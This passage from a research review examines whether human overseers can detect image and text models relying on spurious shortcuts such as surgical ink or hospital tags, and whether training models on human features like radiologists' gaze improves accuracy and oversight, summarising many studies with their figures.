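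The difference matters for deciding whether to keep people involved. If people are only more cautious about robots, a developer could get many of the same corrections by making Sonnet refuse more readily. If people notice a danger that Sonnet misses, greater caution would mostly make Sonnet refuse safe tasks more often. To find out which is true, researchers would have to change one detail of a task at a time, such as whether a pan contains water or oil, and see whether the change affects people's answers, Sonnet's or both.

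## Can an overseer notice that a model relies on the wrong feature?

A researcher has to suspect that oil in a pan matters before testing whether a model responds to it. Overseers often have no such suspicion. They may also have either of two jobs, spotting a wrong answer in one case or spotting a wrong feature behind many answers, some of them correct.

A dermatologist can overrule the melanoma network's false alarms without thinking about ink. But the network also flagged all 23 inked melanomas, and someone who reviewed only those results would have found nothing to correct, even if the ink had raised the scores. To detect reliance on a wrong feature, an overseer needs evidence about what the model would have done without it. Developers often hope that an explanation, such as an importance map laid over the image, will help.

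### Planting a shortcut

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations reveal a shortcut that the user does not already suspect. They built the shortcuts themselves so that they would know the right answer. In one task, a network sorted X-rays of children's hands into five stages of development. They pasted a hospital tag onto the training images from one stage, pre-puberty, so that the tag identified that stage. In other versions, they added stripes or blurred the background. They repeated this with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

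They then checked that each network had learned its shortcut. They took images that the network had placed in other stages, added the tag, and measured how often the answer changed:

score = P(answer becomes "pre-puberty" once the tag is added)

A network that scored above 0.85 counted as relying on the tag, and one that scored below 0.1 for all three artefacts counted as normal.

The researchers tested three kinds of explanation. The first was importance maps, made with four gradient methods. The second, *concept activation*, measures how sensitive the model's answer is to a concept, such as the wrist, that the user chooses and illustrates with example images. The third lists the training images that most influenced an answer.

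All three methods could reveal the tag to a user who already suspected it and chose the right images or concept to test. Even then, the maps and the concept method did poorly at revealing the blurred background. If a user had no suspicion and tested only the parts of the hand that a radiologist would inspect, the concept scores did not differ significantly between the normal network and the one that relied on the tag. The lists of training images could even be falsely reassuring. When a network relied on a shortcut, more of the top-ranked images came from the same class as the image being explained, which is what a user would expect from a good network.

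The maps also raised false alarms. The table shows how closely they resembled a map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. (SmoothGrad averages the gradients from many noisy copies of an image.)

| Images and network | Plain gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, relies on tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands, ignores tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
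| Dogs, relies on tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs, ignores tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

On the dog photographs, the maps highlighted the tag about as strongly when the network did not use it as when the network relied on it. One likely reason is that some methods produce maps that depend on the image as well as on the network. Guided Backpropagation behaves much like an edge detector, and a printed tag has sharp edges.

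Finally, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed network. The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible shortcuts. Among people who were not warned, the median rating of a network with a shortcut was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation, so no unwarned group clearly rejected it. Among people who were warned, only those shown the concept method's explanations rejected it, with a median of 2. They also gave the normal network only a 3, so they may have become more suspicious in general.

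### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations do contain evidence of unknown shortcuts. They first criticised the similarity scores because, in a toy task, an ideal importance map scored 1.000 for revealing a known artefact, but a map of pure noise still scored 0.965. The numbers in the table above may therefore be a poor measure of what the maps reveal, although this objection does not affect the experiment with 200 people.

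Their alternative was to train a second model, a detector, to tell from an explanation whether the network behind it relied on a shortcut. The lowest average loss that any detector can reach, measured in bits, is

minimum loss = 1 − D(E₁, E₀)

E₁ and E₀ are the explanations from networks with and without the shortcut, and D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how different the two sets are. If the sets are identical, D is 0, and neither a detector nor a person can do better than guessing. D is 1 if they never overlap, which makes a perfect detector possible. Real detectors do not reach the minimum, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead, where guessing scores 0.5.

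For each of three artefacts (a small square, a stripe and random noise), the researchers trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the detector on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on the other 30 of each. On simple computer-generated images, its accuracy ranged from 0.57 to 1.00, depending on the artefact and the type of explanation. With importance maps of three-dimensional scenes, accuracy was at least 0.98, even when the image had no artefact and belonged to an unrelated class. The researchers saw nothing obvious in those maps that would alert a person to the shortcut.

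But the detector was trained on 140 networks labelled by whether they relied on the artefact, and the test networks had the same artefact. An overseer usually has one network and no labels. To build 70 networks with the right shortcut, they would already need to know what to look for. So explanations may contain enough information for software to find a shortcut that people miss when they look at the same explanations.

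### Biased advice in a hospital

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) is a randomised study of 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at the chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause.

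Each participant first judged two cases alone and then six with a model's advice. The advice came from a standard model in three cases and was systematically biased in the other three. A random half of the participants also saw importance maps. Accuracy without advice was 73.0%, and the table shows changes from this baseline in percentage points.

| Source of the advice | Advice only | Advice and importance map |
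|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The maps reduced the damage from biased advice by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. A moderate benefit is therefore possible, but the maps probably did not offset most of the damage.

Some of the maps gave a visible clue that the model was relying on the wrong feature. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that one biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over, and its maps highlighted bones instead of lungs. A clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was wrong for pneumonia and give the advice less weight. Because a map shows only a location, the clinician would also have had to infer that the model was responding to age. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic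 accuracy*, two-thirds of the participants did not know that patients' demographics could bias a model. Each participant also saw only three biased cases, which is very few for noticing a pattern.

Importance maps may add little even when the model is sound. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. A model's predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding importance maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain was not statistically significant.

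More information can also make a wrong feature harder to notice. Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026), in *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, built a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted failure for every Black man and a pass for everyone else. Its accuracy was 93.7%, lower than the 94.8% achieved by predicting that everyone would pass.

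Eighty-three people each judged eight candidates with the model's help. One group saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note on where the model came from. A second group also saw accuracy figures, and a third saw those figures along with charts of the candidate's grades and other details. All the information was correct, but the charts covered features that the model ignored. The third group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Nobody worked out the model's rule, and only three people got part of it. In the group with the least information, 12 of 28 people raised concerns about race or gender, more than in either other group.

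### Explanations and wrong answers

Most recent trials test only whether people can spot wrong answers. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The model was wrong about two of them. Its advice raised participants' average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The effect, shown here in percentage points, depended on the type of explanation and on whether the model was right.

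| What people saw with the prediction | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Importance map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Written explanations helped most when the classifier was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, so they seem to have made people more willing to follow the classifier without making them better at judging it. A separate language model, GPT-4V, wrote these explanations to fit the classifier's answers. It could describe an irregular border even if the classifier had used a different feature, so checking the border would test GPT-4V's argument without revealing the classifier's reasons.

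Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors on a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. The doctors' first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without the model, and its advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice made almost no difference to their accuracy, whichever explanation came with it. Xu and colleagues conclude that expertise protected the doctors, citing 320 medical students who did the same task and relied on the model more.

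However, the doctors would have been wrong about nearly nine cases in ten without help, so following bad advice could not lower their accuracy much. The measure of reliance also has a weakness. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the model was wrong, but this would also be true of someone who ignored the model and didn't know the disease. The higher share of deferential students may therefore be partly due to weaker knowledge.

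The timing of the model's advice may also matter. Among doctors who received written explanations, the share who were deferential was 19 percentage points higher when they saw the advice before making their own diagnosis. Average final accuracy was about the same in either order.

A trial from April 2026 seems more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases each, with either no advice or advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Radiologists who saw a step-by-step explanation were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without advice. The 5.0-point gain among those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation was not statistically significant.

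Spitzer and colleagues' figures on wrong advice give little support to their suggestion that the explanations helped radiologists correct the model's errors. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time with step-by-step explanations, and 25% to 31% of the time with the diagnosis alone. With a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice 63% to 80% of the time. Whether the explanation was correct made little difference.

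The step-by-step advice was also right slightly more often than the bare diagnosis, on 80% of cases against 75%. An analysis that adjusted for this difference still found a benefit from the step-by-step format. A second analysis included only cases on which all the formats were equally right or wrong. It found no significant benefit, but it had fewer cases.

How well people know the material may matter more for spotting errors than the explanation they are given. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, showed 96 English speakers a network's readings of handwritten digits, each with three similar training images as an explanation. People spotted 77% of the errors on familiar digits, but only 43% on digits in Kannada, an Indian script. They had seen a printed example of each Kannada digit but did not know how much the handwritten forms could vary, and the similar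 images did not make up for that.

### Grading the tests again

People who oversee a model with little information about it may do its job themselves. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) describes four workshops with 12 experienced graders from psychology and computer science. The participants had 20 minutes to check a model's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. They had a sample solution and the points the model had awarded.

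Most participants began by grading every answer themselves and comparing their grades with the model's. They found this slow and frustrating, and realised they could not finish. One psychologist said the layout looked like an ordinary exam, so "I reverted to old habits of grading exams". Another said it was hard to focus on overseeing the system with so little information about it.

Regrading answers is a sensible way to look for a model's mistakes, and overseers who reach their own verdict first avoid being swayed by the model's suggestion, as people were in the experiments on assistance. But this method relies entirely on the overseer's own cues. Suppose the model gives extra points for long answers. A grader might correct a few of these scores and attribute the errors to chance, and would have no reason to question a long answer that deserved its high mark. To see the pattern, the grader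 would have to compare long and short answers of the same quality.

After trying the task, the participants suggested better approaches. All four groups wanted to sort or group the answers and check only some of them, such as unusual answers or those with full or zero marks. Several participants wanted to see the model's confidence, although this would not help with errors that the model makes confidently. Two groups left out the button for accepting or rejecting each grade because it encourages people to regrade every answer. Faas and colleagues did not measure how many errors people found, so these ideas still need testing.

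### Which aids help

Once someone has a candidate feature, it becomes much easier to look for the right evidence. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in models that classify text, starts with a list of candidates and screens each one on many examples. It looks at cases where the feature points to one label but the correct label is different, and compares them with cases that lack the feature. For the melanoma network, these would be benign moles with and without ink. If r₁ and r₀ are the shares that the network calls melanoma in the two groups, n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of moles, and r is the share in both groups combined, then

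z = (r₁ − r₀) / √(r(1 − r)(1/n₁ + 1/n₀))

The network raised false alarms on 58 of 107 inked moles and 17 of 107 unmarked ones. If the two groups had been different moles, the z-score for the difference would be about 5.9. A z-score above about 1.64 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time if ink made no difference. With the same rates but only five moles in each group, it would be about 1.3, too low to rule out chance. An overseer who sees a few cases a day and keeps no totals could easily miss even an effect this large.

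Seeing many cases together can reveal a pattern but not its cause. Surgeons ink the moles that worry them, so inked moles may look more like melanoma even when they are benign. A network that didn't use ink as a feature might still mistake more of these benign moles for melanoma. *UNMASK* therefore follows the screening by altering the feature in the inputs and running the model again. Winkler and colleagues did this when they photographed the same moles with and without ink.

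When nobody suspects a particular feature, generated counterfactual images can suggest one. Dermatologists auditing skin cancer classifiers noticed pinkness this way. One counterfactual is rarely enough, because a model may use several features. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) recommends generating a varied set for each original image to reveal all the features that matter.

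There is less evidence that counterfactuals help people without such expertise. In one experiment described in the review of medical imaging, 118 non-experts rated counterfactual images higher than two kinds of importance map for understanding, trust and satisfaction. But greater trust is undesirable if the model relies on a shortcut.

Language models' explanations of their own answers are another source of candidate features. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) finds that these explanations help a second model predict what the first will do. But some explanations leave out a feature that affects the answer or mention one that does not, so these candidates need the same test on changed inputs.

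A hospital can run such tests before it puts a network into use, when no patient is waiting.

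## Does training a model on human features improve its accuracy and robustness?

If tests show that a melanoma network responds to surgical ink, its developers can collect photographs without ink and train it again. They can also keep the photographs and change what the training rewards. *Shared-feature training* rewards a model for using the features people use, as well as for giving the right answer. Most versions minimise a total of the form

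loss = task loss + λ · human penalty

The task loss measures how wrong the model's answers are. The human penalty measures how far the model departs from a record of human judgement, such as the parts of a picture that people marked. λ sets how much the penalty counts. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary training, while a very large λ trains the model to match people but makes it worse at its task.

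The methods differ mainly in which human data they use: regions to ignore, regions that people clicked on or looked at, judgements of similarity, or named concepts. Regions show only where people find evidence, so a model can avoid a penalty for using other regions and still use a different feature in the same place.

### Regions to ignore

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised networks for being sensitive to parts of the input that a person had marked as irrelevant. Their loss has three terms:

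loss = −Σ y·log ŷ + λ₁ Σ (A · ∂(Σ log ŷ)/∂x)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

The first term is cross-entropy, a standard task loss. In it, ŷ is the probability the network gives to each possible answer, and y is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others, so the term is small when the network is confident and right. In the second term, A is 1 for each pixel marked as irrelevant and 0 elsewhere. The derivative is a kind of gradient importance map, so the term grows if small changes to the marked pixels would change the output. The third term keeps the network's weights θ small, a common precaution against memorising the training data.

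Ross and colleagues penalised sensitivity to irrelevant pixels instead of rewarding sensitivity to relevant ones. A confident network can have a near-zero gradient even at pixels that matter, and nobody knows in advance how large the gradient there should be.

To test the method, the researchers added a small grey square to one corner of each picture in a set of handwritten digits. In the training pictures, the square's shade indicated the digit, which gave the network a shortcut. In the test pictures, the shade was random. Without the penalty, the network got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level the network reaches on ordinary digits.

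A shortcut also makes it harder to choose λ₁. Developers usually pick the value that gives the best accuracy on data held back from training. But if those data also contain the shortcut, using no penalty will seem best. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size.

They also tried the method without human marks, by training one network, marking the pixels with the largest gradients as irrelevant, and training a second network to avoid them. On the digits, the second network already reached normal accuracy. An expert would still have to judge which of the resulting networks relied on the best features, but would not have to identify the shortcut beforehand.

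### Regions that people click on

The *neural harmonizer* of Fel and colleagues compares a network's gradient map g with the ClickMe map φ that players made for the same photograph:

loss = λ₁ Σᵢ ‖z(Pᵢ(g))⁺ − z(Pᵢ(φ))⁺‖ + cross-entropy + λ₂ Σ θ²

- Pᵢ makes a series of smaller and blurrier copies of each map, so that the penalty covers broad areas as well as fine detail.
- z subtracts a map's average and divides by its standard deviation, so that only the relative importance of different areas counts.
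- The plus sign sets everything below average to zero, which limits the comparison to the areas that matter most to the network or to people.
- The double bars measure the distance between the two resulting maps.

The other two terms are the same as in the method for ignoring regions. Photographs without a human map contribute only to those two.

Fel and colleagues trained four networks on human features. For a vision transformer, the match with people's clicks rose from 28.7% to 72.6% of the human level, and accuracy on ImageNet improved by 4%. VGG16 and ResNet-50 improved similarly. EfficientNetB0's match with people also rose substantially, but its accuracy barely improved. The trade-off between accuracy and human-like maps seen across the 84 ordinary networks is therefore not inevitable.

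One result suggests that the training changed how the network recognises objects and didn't only make its gradients more human-like. In the half-second animal test, as the pictures revealed more of the important pixels, the harmonized transformer's accuracy rose in much the same way as people's, although it had not trained for this. The ordinary transformer needed more of the picture.

The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute to the human maps. The researchers checked that the same training routine without the harmonizer reproduced the published accuracy for ResNet-50 and VGG16, but they did not check this for the transformer, which benefited most. Their main comparison is also with networks trained without maps, rather than with networks trained on the wrong maps.

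### Where radiologists look

Clicking takes extra work, whereas an eye tracker can record radiologists during their normal reading. Wang, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Follow My Eye*, used gaze to train networks that grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 (healthy) to 4. Two radiologists supplied the gaze recordings. The penalty compares the network's importance map A with the gaze map G:

penalty = (1 / 2σ²) · average of (A − G)² + log σ

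The network learns σ along with its weights. If gaze is a noisy guide, a larger σ reduces the penalty for departing from it, while the log σ term keeps σ from growing so large that gaze no longer affects training. The table shows the share of 1,000 test X-rays that a small network, ResNet-18, graded correctly.

| Training images | Without gaze | With gaze for 100 images | Gain in percentage points |
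|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.447 | 0.499 | 5.2 |
| 400 | 0.510 | 0.581 | 7.1 |
| 600 | 0.544 | 0.580 | 3.6 |
| 800 | 0.598 | 0.612 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.604 | 0.628 | 2.4 |

Gaze helped more with 200 or 400 images than with 800 or 1,000. But the number of gaze recordings stayed at 100, so the share of images with gaze fell from half at 200 images to a tenth at 1,000. The smaller gains might reflect this falling share rather than the larger amount of data. Results for a bigger network, ResNet-50, are inconclusive because Wang and colleagues report two different accuracies for it with gaze and 1,000 images, 0.649 and 0.617. It scored 0.616 without gaze, so gaze either helped noticeably or made almost no difference.

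The same radiologists also drew boxes around the signs of arthritis. Training on the boxes worked about as well as training on gaze, though gaze took 31% to 60% less time to collect. Both probably helped by showing where the disease was. Using 200 gaze recordings instead of 100 did not consistently improve results.

Two models from 2026 apply gaze to chest X-rays on a larger scale. *Seeing Like Radiologists* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents CoGaze, a model trained on 240,422 X-rays, of which only 1,711 (0.71%) had gaze recordings. In these recordings, an eye tracker recorded where radiologists looked while they described what they saw. A training penalty encourages the model to link each spoken description to the part of the image the radiologist was looking at.

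The researchers then had the model write reports and checked them for 14 kinds of finding. They scored the reports with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of reported findings that are correct with the share of true findings that are reported. Adding the gaze penalty to a basic version of the model raised F1 from 0.507 to 0.522.

That gain is small, and other choices mattered as much. The full model, which also learned from disease labels, scored 0.525. It scored 0.509 when the penalty weighted every spot the radiologist looked at equally, and 0.499 without the patient's symptoms and history. With only 18 gaze recordings, the full model scored 0.489, less than the basic version without any gaze data. Either using so few recordings lowers the score, or scores vary this much for unrelated reasons. Liu and colleagues don't report the range of scores across repeated training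 runs.

The second model is GazeX, which Lee and colleagues trained on radiologists' eye movements from the existing REFLACX dataset. It learns where radiologists look on an X-ray and in what order. Removing any of its three gaze-related components made its reports less accurate, with the largest drops coming from the components that handle the path and order of gaze. GazeX also did well on a set of X-rays it had not trained on. But removing a component removes a whole training task along with the human information in it, so this comparison cannot show that the improvement required real gaze data.

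### Similarity judgements and named concepts

People can also teach a model which things belong together. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, started from the large collection of human odd-one-out choices. Even millions of choices cover only a small part of what a vision model has to recognise, so the researchers used them to train a *teacher*, an existing vision model whose internal numbers they adjusted until its choices resembled people's. The teacher made the same choice as people on 61.7% of sets, against a noise ceiling of about 67%.

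The teacher then judged new sets of three ImageNet images. For each set, it gave a probability for each choice instead of a single answer, which preserved the difference between easy and ambiguous sets. Finally, the researchers trained other models, the *students*, to reproduce these probabilities.

The student models changed most on broad distinctions. In one ordinary model, pictures of lizards were close to pictures of some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. After training, they were closer to pictures of other animals. On sets that mixed very different categories, the models' agreement with people's majority choice rose from 36–57% to 66–69%, slightly above the 62% agreement between people.

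Accuracy on other tasks also improved. When the students had to learn new categories from one labelled picture each, their accuracy rose in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also rose when the test pictures showed different subtypes of a category from the training pictures. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because models tend to misclassify them, every model improved, by up to 9.5 percentage points. According to Muttenthaler and colleagues, this is comparable to the best methods designed for robustness. Some of the gain could still come from what the teacher had learned before it was trained on human choices.

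A *concept bottleneck* builds human features into the model's structure. One part of the model predicts concepts that people have named, and a second part sees only those predictions:

c = h(x), then y = f(c)

For a mole, the concepts c might include an irregular border, several colours and asymmetry. Training penalises errors in the concepts as well as in the diagnosis, so someone has to label the concepts in the training pictures. The second part of the model cannot use ink directly, but ink could still affect the diagnosis by raising the score for a concept such as an irregular border. The model also cannot use any sign that nobody has named as a concept. For example, a model limited to lumps, edges and calcium specks could not use the texture of healthy-looking breast tissue.

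### Would any constraint help?

Any extra constraint can make a network more accurate on new data by making it harder for the network to memorise the training data or rely on one easy pattern. Engineers call this *regularisation*. A network trained on human features might therefore improve because of the added constraint rather than because the features are human. Researchers can test this by repeating the training with wrong features in place of the human ones.

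*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) tested training on human features in visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. Such models often guess from the question alone. For example, if most bananas in the training data are yellow, a model can answer "yellow" without using the picture. To expose this guessing, the researchers used a dataset in which the frequency of each answer differs between training and testing. They retrained a standard model with two methods, HINT and SCR, that reward it for relying on regions of the picture that people consider relevant. Then they replaced those regions with irrelevant or random ones.

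| Regions used in training | Test accuracy, HINT | Test accuracy, SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Relevant, according to people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The human regions made no difference to accuracy. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the methods worked by disrupting what the model had learned about common answers. On the training questions, accuracy fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. In an ordinary dataset, where guessing from the question still works, training on human regions lowered test accuracy from 64.4% to 61.3%. The researchers also tried a penalty that used no regions and pushed the scores of all answers towards zero. With this penalty applied to 1% of the training data, the model reached 48.9% accuracy.

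Later work partly answers this objection. *VisFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) combined penalties that trained a model to answer correctly from the important regions alone, be unsure when it saw only unimportant regions, ignore changes to unimportant regions, and produce an importance map like people's. This raised accuracy by up to 4.7 percentage points on test questions with a different mix of answers from the training questions, but the improvement did not appear with random regions. Predictions were more accurate when the model's map both resembled people's and reflected what the model used, but not when it only resembled people's.

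The human regions in such experiments can also be poor. *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (2024) examined a dataset in which software marks an object as relevant if it overlaps with the right location. It found that the software marked an average of 5.4 objects per question, of which only 2.6 matched in meaning. If more than half of the "relevant" objects are irrelevant, a comparison with random regions will understate how much good human data could help.

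The clearest evidence that real human data can matter comes from robots. Pani, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *GazeAct*, recorded the eye movements of 20 people as they steered robot arms by watching the robot's camera feed. They then trained a model to control the robot from the same pictures and a written instruction. The penalty compares G, the share of a person's gaze on each patch of the picture, with S, the share of the model's attention on that patch:

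penalty = λ Σ G · log(G / S)

The training penalty is zero if the model's attention exactly matches the person's gaze, and large if the model gives little attention to a patch that the person looked at. The robot needs no eye tracker after training. Over 18 tasks, with 100 attempts each, training with gaze raised the average success rate from 48.1% to 58.6%, and success improved on every task. On six of the tasks, the researchers replaced real gaze with other targets.

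| Target for the model's attention | Average success on six tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 59.5% |
| Same attention everywhere | 49.5% |
| Middle of the picture | 55.5% |
| Gaze predicted by software | 67.2% |
| Real gaze | 73.5% |

The penalty based on real gaze gave the best results on all six tasks. Penalties that spread attention evenly or concentrated it in the middle did worse than no penalty, so constraining attention was not enough by itself. Predicted gaze gave more than half of the benefit of real gaze, but this isn't evidence against the usefulness of human features, because the prediction software was built to estimate where people look.

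The penalty also had to be weak to help. The results for real gaze are for a penalty weight of λ = 0.001. At 0.01, average success was 58.0%, slightly below ordinary training, and at 10 it was 38.0%. Since the result is so sensitive to λ, the ranking of the targets may depend partly on how well the chosen value suited each one. A stricter control would pair each picture with real gaze from a different picture, so that the gaze was just as concentrated but in the wrong place.

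The robot and question-answering results are compatible. The question-answering test was built around a shortcut, guessing the answer from the question alone, so anything that disrupted the shortcut raised the score. The robot tasks had no such shortcut built in. A robot has to find the handle or button it is meant to use, and pushing its attention elsewhere makes the task harder.

### Learned attention and radiologists' own gaze

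Real gaze is not always the best target. *Following the Diagnostic Trace* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with two parts. One learns from recordings of radiologists to predict where their attention would go in a chest X-ray, and the other uses the predicted attention to make a diagnosis. The researchers tested the model on collapsed lungs, using eye tracking, and on tuberculosis, using one radiologist's mouse movements. They also replaced the predicted attention with other kinds.

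| Attention used for diagnosis | Accuracy, collapsed lung | Accuracy, tuberculosis |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.2% | 88.4% |
| Random | 82.4% | 90.9% |
| Radiologists' own | 86.0% | 91.3% |
| Learned from radiologists | 88.4% | 92.4% |
| Learned and radiologists' own | 88.8% | 92.6% |

Learned attention worked better than the radiologists' own in both tests. Wu and colleagues suggest that radiologists sometimes look at harmless structures that seem suspicious, or miss part of a collapsed lung. A prediction based on many recordings would smooth out such quirks. The learned attention is not purely human, because the part of the model that produces it also trained on the correct diagnoses. It could therefore learn to favour areas that help with the diagnosis, whether or not radiologists look there.

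The differences are small. If the test set for collapsed lungs had 250 images, which would fit the accuracies, learned attention was right on only six more images than the radiologists' own attention. For tuberculosis, random attention gave most of the improvement that the radiologist's real mouse path gave. This gives some support to the objection that any constraint might help, at least for mouse paths.

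In the robot study, by contrast, real gaze worked better than predicted gaze, probably because the robot researchers used ready-made software to predict gaze, while Wu and colleagues trained theirs on the same kind of image, with the diagnoses as an additional guide.

### When human features help

Training a model on human features can reduce the data it needs if those features are easy to learn. Ross and colleagues showed this with tiny coloured pictures that a network could sort by either of two rules. In one, the four corners had the same colour, and in the other, three pixels in the top row all had different colours. Ordinary networks always learned the corner rule, and needed almost 10,000 examples to reach 95% accuracy. When the researchers penalised networks for using anything except the corners, fewer than 100 examples were enough. But when they penalised use of the corners, which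 left the harder rule, accuracy was lower than in ordinary training until the network had plenty of data. A doctor's preferred sign could likewise take a lot of data to teach if it is subtle.

The case for training a model on human features is strongest when developers know about a shortcut and can easily mark it in the image, as with surgical ink. Other shortcuts are spread across the image. A network could identify the hospital from almost any part of an X-ray, and an even pink tint covers a whole photograph. A shortcut can also overlap with what the expert examines. If a chest drain lies across the lung, a model trained on a radiologist's gaze could still rely on the drain. For shortcuts like these, developers would do better to change the property in the training images, for instance by varying the tint at random.

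Training on human features also seems to help when conditions change, but perhaps no more than when they stay the same. In the robot study, success rose by 11 percentage points in familiar scenes and by 10 when the researchers moved objects or added distractions. Ying and colleagues found that several measures of "right reasons", such as whether a model ignores unimportant regions, were no better than accuracy on familiar data at predicting how well the model would do on changed data. A hospital that buys a model trained on radiologists' gaze would still need to test it on its own patients.

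All these methods assume that the human features are good. On mammograms, networks use fine detail outside the regions that radiologists mark. If that detail is a real sign of cancer, training the networks on the marked regions would make them worse. A model trained to rely only on what pathologists already looked for might never have picked out the tumour cells near fat that predict survival in bowel cancer.

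## Do shared features make a model easier to oversee?

Developers might accept a less accurate model if people could catch more of its mistakes. Suppose one model is wrong on 8% of cases and its overseer catches half of the errors, while another is wrong on 5% and its overseer catches a tenth. The first overseer misses 4 errors per 100 cases, and the second misses 4.5. The case for shared features therefore depends on how many errors people catch.

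### What a direct test would need

A direct test would use two equally accurate models that differ only in whether they use human features. Researchers would randomly assign overseers from one pool to the two models and count how many wrong outputs each group rejected. They would also need to count the right outputs each group rejected, because an overseer who rejects everything catches every error.

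Average accuracy is not enough to judge how well people oversee a model. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), seeing a model's predictions raised people's accuracy by 5.1% on images the model classified correctly but lowered it on images it misclassified. Overall, people did worse than without the predictions.

*Cognitive Alignment At No Cost* (2026) shows how to make a suitable pair of models. The researchers tuned one vision transformer on records of where people looked in each picture, and a control on the same amount of gaze data matched to the wrong pictures. The first model's attention resembled people's more closely than the control's did. Before using such a pair, researchers would still have to check that the models were equally accurate. They would also have to check that the models responded to different features, since attention shows only a location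 in the picture.

The test would also have to be large. To reliably tell a 50% catch rate from a 60% one, researchers would need about 390 judgements of wrong outputs per model, even if every judgement were independent. If the models are right 90% of the time, overseers would have to make about 3,900 judgements per model to reach that number. Researchers could include a higher share of wrong outputs, but overseers might then become more suspicious than they would be at work.

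No published study seems to have run this test. The nearest ones each lack an important part of it.

### Helping people with human-like models

Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, came closest. They trained one version of a network on labels alone. They trained another on labels and on crowdworkers' judgements about which of two pictures looked more like a third:

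loss = λ · task loss + (1 − λ) · Σ max(d(reference, chosen) − d(reference, other) + 1, 0)

Here d is the distance between the network's internal numbers for two pictures. The second term is zero when the picture people chose is closer to the reference than the other picture is by at least 1. The researchers set λ to 0.5, which gives the two terms equal weight.

People without special training then classified new pictures. With each one, they saw the most similar training picture from each class, as chosen by one of the networks. The table shows how often they were right.

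| How the examples were chosen | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or healthy lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on labels and human similarity | 95.3% | 79.1% |
| Network trained on labels only | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| At random | 77.5% | 65.9% |

The human-like network was clearly better at choosing examples that people could use. But participants never saw either network's predictions, so they had nothing to accept or reject. There would also have been few errors to catch, since the labels-only network's 97.5% accuracy on butterflies and moths implies one mistake in 40 test pictures.

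In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues, 2022), participants had to tell photographs of real faces from computer-generated ones, first alone and then with the help of a model's decisions. Only some of the models had trained on the areas that people marked as important. The study had 1,560 participants, including those in follow-up experiments.

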